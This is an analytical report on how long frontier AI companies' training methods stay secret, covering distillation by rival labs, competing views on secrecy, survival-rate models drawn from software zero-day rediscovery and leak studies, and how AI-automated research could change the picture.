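In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how companies that spend so much less can stay only months behind. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models.

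Developers trying to catch up have little advantage in inventing better methods. A shortage of computing power may push them towards efficient ideas such as DeepSeek's GRPO, but they need a lot of it to test whether an idea works at large scale. The leaders can also pay more for researchers.

Copying should help more, especially after a release has shown that something is possible. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a new training run, while the leaders kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research. The leaders can also copy their rivals, which is easy when those rivals publish their weights and papers.

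A three-month training run would use up most of a four-month lag. A company that catches up that quickly must have started before its rival's release or improved a model it already had, as DeepSeek did when it added reasoning to an existing base model.

Epoch AI thinks distillation most helps companies with less computing power. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. Distillation needs little data by the standards of AI training. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

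Distillation has limits. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 83.9 per cent on a standard set of competition mathematics problems but only 28.9 per cent on the harder AIME, far below R1. Distilled models may also do well mainly on the tests their makers had in mind. Developing reasoning for many kinds of task still takes large-scale reinforcement learning, and leading developers can withhold their best models from rivals. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but doesn't close it. It calls the evidence patchy, and Olmo 3's saving was in training data, which doesn't convert neatly into computing power.

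In January 2025 OpenAI suspected one Chinese company, DeepSeek, of distilling its models. By early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published reports of Chinese companies distilling theirs. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, calls Anthropic's report the most detailed. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude that it judged to be attempts at distillation. All three American companies said such distillation broke their terms of service.

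Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. She doubts anyone can tell from public information how much this helps them, but considers it unlikely to be the main reason they follow so closely. She testified that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't copy a whole model. The accusers also had commercial reasons to explain their rivals' success this way, and counts of accounts and exchanges don't show what the rivals' models learnt.

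Matched scores can be misleading. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score for the agentic era, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. Kimi K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint AISI and CAISI test of how far models could get in exploiting 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder, which reported on the test in August 2026, suggested distillation as a possible reason.

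## Reasons an AI method might stay secret for months or for years

People who know the AI companies well disagree about how long the companies' methods stay secret, and test scores don't measure this. Buck and Anders, writing for Redwood Research, think the companies have few secrets that matter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks well-guarded secrets could put a few American companies years ahead.

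### The case for months

In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders try to measure what staff at AI companies know that outsiders don't. Buck imagines a crystal ball that shows him everything he will know some months from now. He asks how far ahead it would have to see to be as useful to him as a job at a frontier developer, with access to its private information. His answer is 2.5 months, and the median answer from the company staff he has asked is similar.

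That figure covers everything that would help Buck make AI safer, so it doesn't measure how long a secret method lasts. Of these things, he thinks training methods have historically mattered least. A method that halves a company's training costs could be worth billions to a competitor without helping him at all. He would learn more from seeing how companies train their models to behave safely and how capable their unreleased models are. He also talks often with company researchers, and some already tell him things that seem to be important commercial secrets.

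His figure is low because he doubts that companies have much "secret sauce". Open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though the developers of open-weight models have less computing power and worse data. He names only three past secrets about training methods that mattered for safety, including the reasoning method behind o1 and the disappointing result that scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. He thinks OpenAI's staff knew about that result well before outsiders did.

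His remaining example is the Chinchilla result on how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any increase into the model. DeepMind's 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla found that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion. According to Buck and Anders, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew this. Every company that plans a large training run has to make this choice, so it isn't surprising that three of them found the same answer.

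However, they may not have found it independently. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of OpenAI's 2020 paper, and some of his co-authors later founded Anthropic and could have taken unpublished findings with them.

Information also spreads without anyone changing jobs. Buck often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, because some companies closely follow rumours about their competitors. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learnt how its researchers design models. Short ideas leak most easily because someone can explain them in one conversation.

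Aschenbrenner's best reply is that trading firms keep secrets short enough to explain in an hour. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he reports that several people at such firms told him they could destroy their employer's advantage by talking to a competitor for that long. But trading firms commonly bind departing staff with long non-compete agreements, which California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, does not enforce. Trading firms also don't sell a product that competitors can test. The comparison shows what a determined company might achieve, but not how well AI companies keep secrets now.

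Competition doesn't shorten the life of every secret, because competitors don't always work on the same problems. Several companies studied how to spend a training budget because they all had to. Far fewer seem to have pursued reasoning models seriously before o1, although OpenAI's employees reportedly thought other companies had.

### The case for years

Aschenbrenner starts from the trend that better methods were cutting the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. He expected several more orders of magnitude of savings before AI matched human researchers. Because leading companies had stopped publishing, he thought secret methods could soon be worth as much to their holders as having 10 to 100 times the computing power.

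On Aschenbrenner's own trend of half an order of magnitude a year, a company gains a tenfold advantage only if its rivals are two years behind, and a hundredfold advantage only if they are four years behind. A six-month lead gives an advantage of about 1.8 times. He also expected gains from methods that make models more useful without making training cheaper, so the lead could be somewhat shorter. Even so, his argument requires American companies to be years ahead "by default", which was the point in dispute.

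In 2024 he predicted that the gaps between companies, between countries, and between open and closed models would widen dramatically within a couple of years. Two years later, most estimates put open models three to seven months behind closed ones. He could answer that he expected wide gaps only if companies guarded their secrets, which he thought they were failing to do. Short gaps fit both his theory that rivals obtain secrets through leaks and Buck and Anders' view that there is little to obtain. Buck and Anders also acknowledge that distillation probably hides part of the gap in methods.

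Aschenbrenner proposed much tighter security. He thought only dozens of people at a company need the key details of a given breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor those people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were less optimistic because many techniques are useful only if engineers across the company can apply them.

They illustrate restricted access with an imaginary researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret recipe responds to different data. In a careless company, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can read. In a stricter one, the recipe's team sends her only a summary of the effect she asked about. That answers her question, but she can't spot mistakes in the recipe or suggest improvements. Secrecy held GCHQ back in a similar way, because more than three years passed before someone with the right mathematics heard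 about Ellis's problem.

#### Methods that leave no trace

Customers can use a model without learning what it cost to train. If a new training method halves that cost, the company can keep the saving as profit. Even if it cuts its prices, outsiders can't tell whether it found a more efficient method or is willing to lose money. Disappointing results are even less visible because they don't lead to products. If a company learns that an expensive approach doesn't work and says nothing, its rivals may spend a year testing it.

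A method that leaves little trace in a product gives rivals less to imitate than o1 did, but they can still discover it independently. Chinchilla-style training was one such method, and at least three companies knew about it by 2022. A rival learns of a disappointing result by running the same experiment, so such a result stays secret only until another company can afford to run it.

#### Methods that work only at large scale

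Small groups may fail to find a method because it does little for small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C units of computing power to reach a result and the new one needs C ÷ f(C), the gain is f(C), which can vary with C.

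The gain from a new method can depend on C, the compute the old method needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new method needs only C to the power of two-thirds. When C is 1,000 units, the new method needs 100, a tenfold gain. When C is a million, it needs 10,000, a hundredfold gain. A laboratory with only ten units of compute would measure a gain of about 2.2 times and might not pursue the method.

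Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer and removed later refinements one at a time, including the rule for updating the parameters from errors. Most had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the gain didn't seem to grow with scale. But switching from the LSTM, an earlier kind of network, to the transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9 at an easy target, 29 at a harder one, and about 77 when they extrapolated to the computing power developers used in 2017. For 2023 they estimated a factor of 352 from the switch to transformers and another 3.7 from Chinchilla. Together these made up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress they could account for.

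This supports only part of the case for long-lived secrets. The largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, yet a university team could see that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with size. A small group can therefore sometimes detect such a method by training models of several sizes and comparing how their performance changes with size. Chinchilla was harder to detect because the two ways of dividing the computing power performed about equally well in the range OpenAI tested in 2020 and diverged only in larger models. DeepSeek's early reasoning experiments also failed on its smaller models.

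The need for large experiments keeps universities and small companies from finding a method, but it hinders other frontier developers much less because they run such experiments anyway. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that even developers on a fixed budget eventually catch up on any test with a maximum score, but they may never catch up on open-ended measures, such as the length of task a model can complete.

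#### Know-how made of many small settings

A company's advantage may lie in its complete training pipeline rather than in a single idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such a pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it much harder to steal than a trick someone can explain in a few sentences. An engineer who leaves remembers some of the settings, and the new employer has to rediscover the rest.

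Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a rival doesn't need to find every improvement. Multiplying the gains they measured separately gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. The benefits partly overlap, so a rival that finds half the improvements probably gets more than half the benefit. But the experiments left out the choice and cleaning of training data. Published estimates of the gains from that work run up to threefold and are very uncertain. Data methods are among the likeliest to stay secret for long, since even developers who release their weights often keep their data mixtures private.

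#### Discoveries that take unusually long

A few delays are much longer than the average. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) tracked record-breaking results in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1, including 385 AI tasks. In every field, new records came in bursts separated by long periods without progress. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

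Their model gives the approximate chance that at least w more attempts will pass before the next record. Here n is the number of attempts so far and Q is the number since the last record:

P = 1/(1 + w/n) × 1/(1 + w/Q)

Suppose researchers have made 1,000 attempts, the last ten without a record. The chance of waiting at least ten more attempts for the next record is about 50 per cent, and the chance of waiting at least 100 more is about 8 per cent. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 50 per cent chance of waiting ten attempts would mean a less than 0.1 per cent chance of waiting 100. If the last 100 attempts had failed, instead of only the last ten, the chance of waiting at least another 100 would rise to about 45 per cent.

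If secret methods last the way leaderboard records do, some will stay secret far longer than is typical, even in a crowded field. That is a large assumption, because the AI data come from public leaderboards, where everyone can see the current best score. The researchers also counted attempts, not months, so more rivals making more attempts would shorten the wait in calendar time.

### Five methods sorted by how easily they escape

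Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect or how much a thief would gain from it. Size is how much someone must learn to reproduce the insight. Access is who needs it for their work. Medium is where it exists, such as in code or in people's heads. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product, and transferability is how well the insight works in other models.

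They mention all five of the methods below but don't rate them individually, so the ratings are judgements. The data-filtering example is the kind of cleaning that produced C4, a large public collection of web text. Paged memory stores a model's record of each conversation in small blocks, so one chip can serve more users.

| Method | Size | Access | Medium | Observability | Transferability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
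| Transformer attention | A few formulas | Most technical staff | Code, weights, memory | Partial, and full if the weights are public | Very high |
| Chinchilla's division of computing power | One sentence | People who plan training runs | Planning documents, memory | Very low, unless the developer discloses the model's size and data | High among language models |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | A short idea with a lot of engineering | Research team, then many engineers | Code, training questions, memory | High for the idea, low for the recipe | High where a program can check the answers |
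| Data filtering | Many rules and choices | Data team | Code, settings, the dataset itself | Very low | Moderate, since other languages need new rules |
| Paged memory | A substantial piece of software | Engineers who run the servers | Code | Low, perhaps as faster or cheaper answers | High on similar chips |

Based on these properties alone, data filtering should stay secret longest, because the whole pipeline is too complicated to explain in a conversation and outsiders can learn little about it from the finished model. Reasoning should be among the shortest-lived secrets, because releasing o1 revealed the idea. Chinchilla should fall in between. A single remark could reveal it, but few people needed to know it and customers couldn't see it.

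However, these properties are a weak guide to whether others will discover a method independently. The Chinchilla result was nearly invisible from outside, but it answered a question that every large developer had to ask.

### When AI systems do the research

Automation could lengthen or shorten the time a method stays secret. If AI agents write the code and run the experiments, fewer employees need to know the method. An agent doesn't move to a competitor or tell friends about its work, and the company can log everything it writes and erase its memory afterwards.

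But agents also gather secrets in one place. Their logs and instructions may describe a method more completely than any employee could, and anyone who copies them gets the full description. If a company trains a model on its internal research notes and sells access to that model, customers might be able to extract some of the notes.

The best evidence on automation comes from Anthropic, which let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study its research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain. METR's index measures tasks that are easy to check,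 so it may overstate the gain.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does less of the work fully autonomously. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. As long as people direct most of the work, many of them need to know the methods, so automation has probably not yet greatly reduced the number of people who could leak one.

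OpenAI describes its own automation mainly as a goal. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

Rivals can use agents too. Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said in a talk published in November 2026 that secrecy would protect companies less than it used to, according to HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*. The article explains that a competitor with capable AI could work out a technology for itself instead of stealing it. The tools are already on sale, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are improving quickly at skills that matter for AI research.

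The effect depends on who speeds up. Suppose that rivals would need 12 months to find a secret method at the old pace, and that some companies then start working twice as fast:

| Who works twice as fast | How long the secret lasts | Progress the holder makes meanwhile, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months | 12 |
| Everyone | 6 months | 12 |
| Only the holder | 12 months | 24 |
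| Only its rivals | 6 months | 6 |

If everyone speeds up equally, the secret lasts half as long but is worth just as much, because the holder gets as far ahead as before. The holder gains most if it alone has the better agents, which a company can arrange by keeping them to itself. AI Frontiers expected companies to do so, since selling a model that speeds up research also speeds up competitors. METR found that Anthropic had three recent unreleased models, trained between July and October. No comparable study exists for OpenAI or Google, so outsiders don't know which row of the table is most accurate.

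AI agents can propose and code hundreds of ideas that human researchers had no time for, which should help rivals find a method that nobody had thought worth trying. But a method that works only in very large models still has to be tested at that scale, and faster coding doesn't much reduce the computing power the test needs.

Automation may also make it harder to tell rediscovery from a leak. When OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether the extensive work he and Levent Alpöge had done with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have contributed. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of a *Science* article, says OpenAI investigated and ruled out any contribution from the two mathematicians' recent Codex activity. Outsiders can't easily check that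 conclusion. An AI developer whose engineers use a competitor's coding tool would face the same doubt.

### Whether a company could hide rapid progress

METR's findings give some support to the worry that a company could automate its research and race ahead without the public knowing. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had not changed, apart from one jump. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) The acceleration became clear only once METR added the unreleased models.

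Sceptics answer that the scale of the work gives it away, because a company needs enormous data centres, a great deal of investors' money and a large staff, any of whom might talk. The data centres are weaker evidence than they seem, because a building full of chips looks the same from outside whether the chips serve customers or run research agents. Raising money from investors reveals more. In early November 2026, in its filing to sell shares to the American public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is a doubling, plausibly because of automation, of the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

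Anthropic could have revealed much less, but it invited METR in and was preparing to sell shares. A company that didn't need outside money would have less reason to disclose anything. Buck and Anders expect competition to push companies towards quick releases for now, but they think a company that pulled clearly ahead could keep its best models private, just when outsiders would most need to know about them.

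A company can also admit that its research has sped up without revealing much about how. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its rivals lack at least some of that information. But Anthropic loses little by redacting too much, so the redactions don't show how valuable the information is.

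### Secrecy rules and the delays behind them

A time limit in a company's secrecy rules could show how long it expects a method to stay valuable, but the rules reported in late 2026 mostly set none. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer might carry its secrets to another. One proposal was to bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

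Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information and let evaluators say whether major redactions had been made. Similarly, METR could disclose in its report that Anthropic had redacted evidence, but not what the evidence was. Anthropic said it decided what to redact based on whether the information could help other developers, which depends on what they already know and not on a date.

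Actualno's *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, which summarises a *Washington Post* report, says Google DeepMind staff objected in November to a non-disparagement clause that many had signed when they were hired. They wanted to be able to warn the public about AI's risks. The clause restricts criticism, so it isn't evidence of how long a training method stays valuable.

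An earlier DeepMind policy set a period of six months. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for that long before publishing them. The delay would gain DeepMind little if it expected rivals to find its methods within weeks, and if it expected to keep them to itself for years, publishing after six months would give up much of its lead. The policy therefore suggests that DeepMind expected much of the competitive value of a typical strategic paper to fade within about six months.

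The six-month embargo is limited evidence of how long DeepMind expects its secrets to last. Publishing helps a company recruit researchers and win credit, so it may release a method that is still valuable. The embargo also applies only to work that DeepMind was willing to publish, so it is little evidence about the company's most valuable methods, which may never become papers.

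## Calculating how long a withheld AI method could last

DeepMind's six-month embargo is one company's guess at how long its methods keep their value. An outsider can make a similar estimate from how often rivals find such methods independently and how often the methods leak. The calculation is simple, but nobody has measured either rate for AI. The nearest measurements come from software security, where researchers have counted how often two people find the same flaw, and from a study of how long large groups keep secrets.

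### The survival formula

Call the rediscovery rate *r* and the leak rate *l*, both per year. If the rates stay constant and neither route affects the other, the chance that a secret survives for *t* years is

S(t) = exp(−(r + l)t)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The formula comes from cutting time into slices. Suppose r + l is 1.1 a year. The chance that the secret ends in any one month is then about 1.1 ÷ 12, or 9.2 per cent, and the chance that it survives 12 months is 0.908 to the power 12, or about 31.5 per cent. Cutting the year into days gives 33.2 per cent, and with ever shorter slices the answer settles at exp(−1.1), which is 33.3 per cent.

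When the annual rate of rediscovery is high, the chance of rediscovery within a year is well below the rate. A rate of 0.8 a year gives a 55 per cent chance in the first year, because 1 − exp(−0.8) is 0.55. At low rates the two are nearly equal, and a rate of 0.1 gives a 9.5 per cent chance.

The median life is the time at which S(t) falls to one half, which is ln 2 ÷ (r + l), or 0.693 ÷ (r + l). Here are two invented cases:

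| | Crowded field | Neglected field |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery rate *r* | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Leak rate *l* | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| A quarter of secrets have ended by | 3.1 months | 1.9 years |
| Median life | 7.6 months | 4.6 years |
| Three quarters have ended by | 15 months | 9.2 years |

Even if a company knew both rates exactly, it could not predict with much confidence how long a single secret would last. In the crowded field, a quarter of secrets are gone after about three months, and another quarter last more than 15 months.

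### Searchers, hints and product releases

The rediscovery rate, *r*, depends on how many groups are looking. Suppose eight companies could find a method, and each would have a rate of 0.1 a year if it worked on the problem. Then *r* is 0.1 if only one company works on it, as in the neglected field, and 0.8 if all eight do. Groups that could find the method but aren't looking add nothing to the rate, which is why so few outsiders rediscovered the NSA's methods in the 1970s.

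A hint can raise both the number of groups looking and the speed of each. Suppose that a company finds a method, keeps it for ten months while *r* is 0.1 and *l* is 0.05, and then releases a product that shows the method is possible. All eight rivals start work, each at a rate of 0.25 instead of 0.1, so *r* jumps to 2. To find the chance of survival after the jump, add up the risk from each period:

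S(t) = exp(−(r₀ + l)T − (r₁ + l)(t − T))

Here *T* is the release date in years after the discovery, and r₀ and r₁ are the rediscovery rates before and after the release. The secret has an 88 per cent chance of lasting until the release. If it does, its median remaining life is about four months. Its median life from discovery is 13 months, compared with 4.6 years if the company had never released anything.

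### How often two people find the same software flaw

A flaw in a widely used program resembles a secret method because one group can find it and keep it secret while others search the same code. Security specialists call it a zero-day flaw until the program's maker releases a fix. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break in.

In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws others had since made public. For the 127 exploits with a known starting date and a clear outcome, they estimated a mean life of 6.9 years (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8).

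They used the survival formula above because the risk of discovery seemed roughly constant as a flaw aged. The formula fits well. With a mean of 6.9 years, it predicts that a quarter of the exploits will have died by 2.0 years, half by 4.8 and three quarters by 9.6. Estimates that didn't assume a constant rate gave 1.5, 5.1 and 9.5 years, so a few more exploits died early than the formula predicts.

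A mean life of 6.9 years corresponds to a discovery rate of 0.145 a year. The study's better-known result is a lower rate, about 0.06. For that result, Ablon and Bogart considered a stockpile whose owner checks it once a year and removes the dead flaws. At each check, outsiders had found a median of 5.76 per cent of the stockpile. The share varied widely from year to year, and the worst years hardly affect the median. The survival estimate's rate is also higher because it leaves out some exploits that were unlikely ever to count as found, such as those for programs that nobody maintains any more.

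Both figures count only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that they therefore don't quite address what worries critics of government stockpiles. A hostile intelligence service that found one of these flaws would also have kept it secret, so the true rate of rediscovery must be higher by an unknown amount.

Some people in the trade expected flaws to last a much shorter time. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the security company Exodus, put the average at about one year and the maximum at three. An average of about one year implies a rate of about 1 a year, seven times the rate from the survival estimate. But Exodus had announced in 2016 that it would tell software makers about the flaws in its customer feed after 90 days, so its recent finds could not have shown how long a flaw lasts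 if everyone who knows about it keeps it secret.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used public and company records to collect 2,679 reports of mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL encryption library. At least two different parties had reported 12.7 per cent of the flaws overall, ranging from 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL to 21.9 per cent for Android. An earlier version of the paper put the shares for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher, partly because Google's automatic testing software had reported some flaws to the database more than once.

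It is tempting to set the 12.7 per cent beside the 5.76 and conclude that rediscovery is twice as common as RAND found. The two numbers measure different things, for several reasons:

* Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only between the first report and the fix, since few people report a flaw after that. Their figure is therefore the share found twice in a short window, not a yearly rate.
* RAND's research group kept flaws that were worth building an exploit for. The public reports include many that are easier to find. At Bugcrowd, a company that pays outsiders for reports, duplicates made up 16.9 per cent in the most serious class and 28.1 per cent in the next.
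* RAND compared one private group with the public. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties, including Google's own testers.

In the Chrome records, the measured rate depends on the time window. A second party had reported 6.9 per cent of the flaws within a month, a rate of 0.86 a year. Over the following two months the share rose only to 9.5 per cent, a rate of about 0.17 a year. The rate may have fallen because flaws stopped being counted once they were fixed, or because the easiest flaws were rediscovered first. Measured rates for software flaws run from 0.06 to about 0.9 a year, and most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

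AI has since made searching faster. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. These companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese companies without access. If doubling the search also doubles *r*, a secret that can end only through rediscovery will last half as long.

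However, the extra disclosures seem to have been mostly flaws that attackers had not found. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers were already using fell by about 70 per cent relative to the Chinese companies, but the number of flaws that attackers used did not change. Mosk counts only published flaws, so the count leaves out any that attackers hold and haven't used.

Outside researchers also changed where they looked for flaws. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other code. The number of people working on a problem can evidently fall when someone else has a visible advantage, although o1 seems to have attracted rivals.

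Software flaws are an imperfect guide to AI methods. A patient searcher can find a flaw by inspecting any copy of the program, whereas a finished AI model contains much less evidence of how it was trained. But software has so many flaws that searchers spread out, while leading AI developers all work on a few valuable problems. This second difference probably matters more for an important method, so the rate at which people rediscover flaws would be too low an estimate for it.

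### Leaks and the number of people who know

The leak rate should grow with the number of people who know the secret. If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to N × p when that chance is small. Grimes (2016) built a model of this kind in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* to test whether large conspiracies could stay hidden.

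He estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. According to Popular Science's *How Many Co-Conspirators Can You Have Before Your Secret Leaks?*, these were the Tuskegee experiment, in which American officials left men with syphilis untreated (secret for nearly 25 years), a scandal over faulty FBI forensic evidence (about six years), and the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme (also about six). Using assumptions that favoured the secret-keepers, he put the chance of a leak at 1 in 250,000 per person per year.

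Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". But at his best-case *p* of 1 in 250,000 per person per year, 1,000 people have a leak rate of only 0.4 per cent a year. It would take about 13 years to reach a 5 per cent chance of exposure and 173 years to reach 50 per cent. His conclusion holds only if a small chance of exposure counts as failure, or if people are much worse at keeping secrets than his best case assumes. All three secrets he used to estimate *p* were eventually exposed, which would make *p* too high, and the estimate also depends on a guess at how many people knew.

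A reader found a mathematical flaw in Grimes's formula, which is recorded with his reply in PLOS One's *Reader Comments* (2016). When the number of people who know a secret changes over time, the formula applies the final leak rate to the whole period instead of adding up the risk year by year. Suppose the rate is 0.2 a year for five years, then falls to 0.1 for five more because half the group has died. The risks add up to 1.5, so the chance of exposure is 78 per cent. Applying the final rate to all ten years gives 1.0, and a chance of 63 per cent. Grimes agreed that his formula understated the risk for shrinking groups, but pointed out that his main results assumed a constant number of people.

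The same mistake would overstate the risk to an AI method when the rate rises after a product release. In the earlier example, the secret has a 50 per cent chance of lasting 13 months. Applying the higher rate to all 13 months would put that chance at 10 per cent.

Grimes's figure is far too low for an AI company. The leak rate of 0.3 in the crowded field would require each of 100 informed employees to have a 0.3 per cent chance of leaking in a year, 750 times his estimate. That seems believable, because his conspirators had to expose themselves to the public, whereas an AI researcher can leak a method just by changing jobs or talking to a friend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated spying through people, and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

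If leaks are proportional to the number of people who know, a company can calculate how much longer a method would stay secret if fewer people had access. Cutting the number from 100 to 25 would lower *l* from 0.3 to 0.075. With *r* at 0.8, the median life would rise only from 7.6 months to 9.5. With *r* at 0.1, it would rise from 21 months to four years. Restricting access therefore helps most with methods that rivals are not close to finding.

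### What one case can prove

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years. That single case gives an estimated mean life of 16 years for such secrets, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is very wide, from about 4 years to over 600. The lower limit is 4.3 years because a secret with that mean life would have a 2.5 per cent chance of lasting 16 years or more, as exp(−16 ÷ 4.3) is about 0.025. The upper limit is 632 years because a secret with that mean life would have a 2.5 per cent chance of ending within 16 years.

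Adding the few comparable cases still leaves a wide range of estimates. If we count the idea of public-key encryption (6.4 years), differential cryptanalysis (16 years) and Soliloquy (2 years) as three independent secrets of the same kind, they lasted 8.1 years on average, and the interval for the mean runs from 3.4 to 39 years. We would need about 30 cases for the upper end to be only twice the lower. The calculation also leaves out secrets that nobody has revealed, and including them would raise the mean.

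The AI record also gives only a rough estimate. DeepSeek released a reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview, and that one gap is consistent with a mean lead of anywhere from 19 days to seven and a half years. Adding RoseTTAFold, which followed AlphaFold 2 by about seven months, gives an average of 141 days, with an interval for the mean of 51 days to about three years.

### Searchers who are not independent

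The formula *r* = number of groups × rate per group assumes that each group searches independently. If eight independent rivals each have a rate of 0.1 per year, the median time to the first rediscovery is about ten months. If they read the same papers, hire from the same universities and agree on what is worth trying, they may all succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the eight act as a single group and the median is about seven years. Real companies lie somewhere between, and no measurement so far shows where.

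Shared influences also cause independent discoveries to bunch together. The Heartbleed flaw sat in released versions of OpenSSL for about two years until, in April 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other. If each had independently faced an average wait of two years, the chance of the second finding it within a week of the first would have been about 1 per cent. Heartbleed isn't a fair sample, because people remember it partly for this coincidence. However, outside researchers also published their own versions of GCHQ's three public-key results within ten months of each other. In both cases, something probably drew several people's attention to the same area.

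Herr and colleagues doubt that the discoveries in their data were independent. Anyone who followed two prominent researchers for several months in 2017 could tell that Microsoft's malware scanner contained flaws worth looking for. The later finders knew where to start, though they still had to do the work, as DeepSeek did.

The assumption of a constant rate can also fail because secrets differ. Suppose half of a company's secrets have a total rate of 2 a year and the other half 0.1, and the company can't tell which are which. A new secret has a 52 per cent chance of surviving its first year. One that survives is probably from the low-rate half, so its chance of surviving a second year is 80 per cent. If all secrets had the same constant rate, age would make no difference. A company should therefore expect a method that has stayed secret for two years to last longer from then on than a new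 one, unless a release or a hint changes the rate.

### Estimates for three kinds of method

We calculated the ranges below for this report, using the survival formula with rates we chose by judgement. They are not published estimates, and the evidence would allow wider ranges.

| Kind of method | *r* per year | *l* per year | Median life | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An idea visible in a released product, such as reasoning training | 1.5 to 5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 6 weeks to 5 months after release | How long the company had it before release |
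| An idea with no outward sign, such as Chinchilla's division of computing power | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 6 months to 3.5 years | How many rivals work on the same problem |
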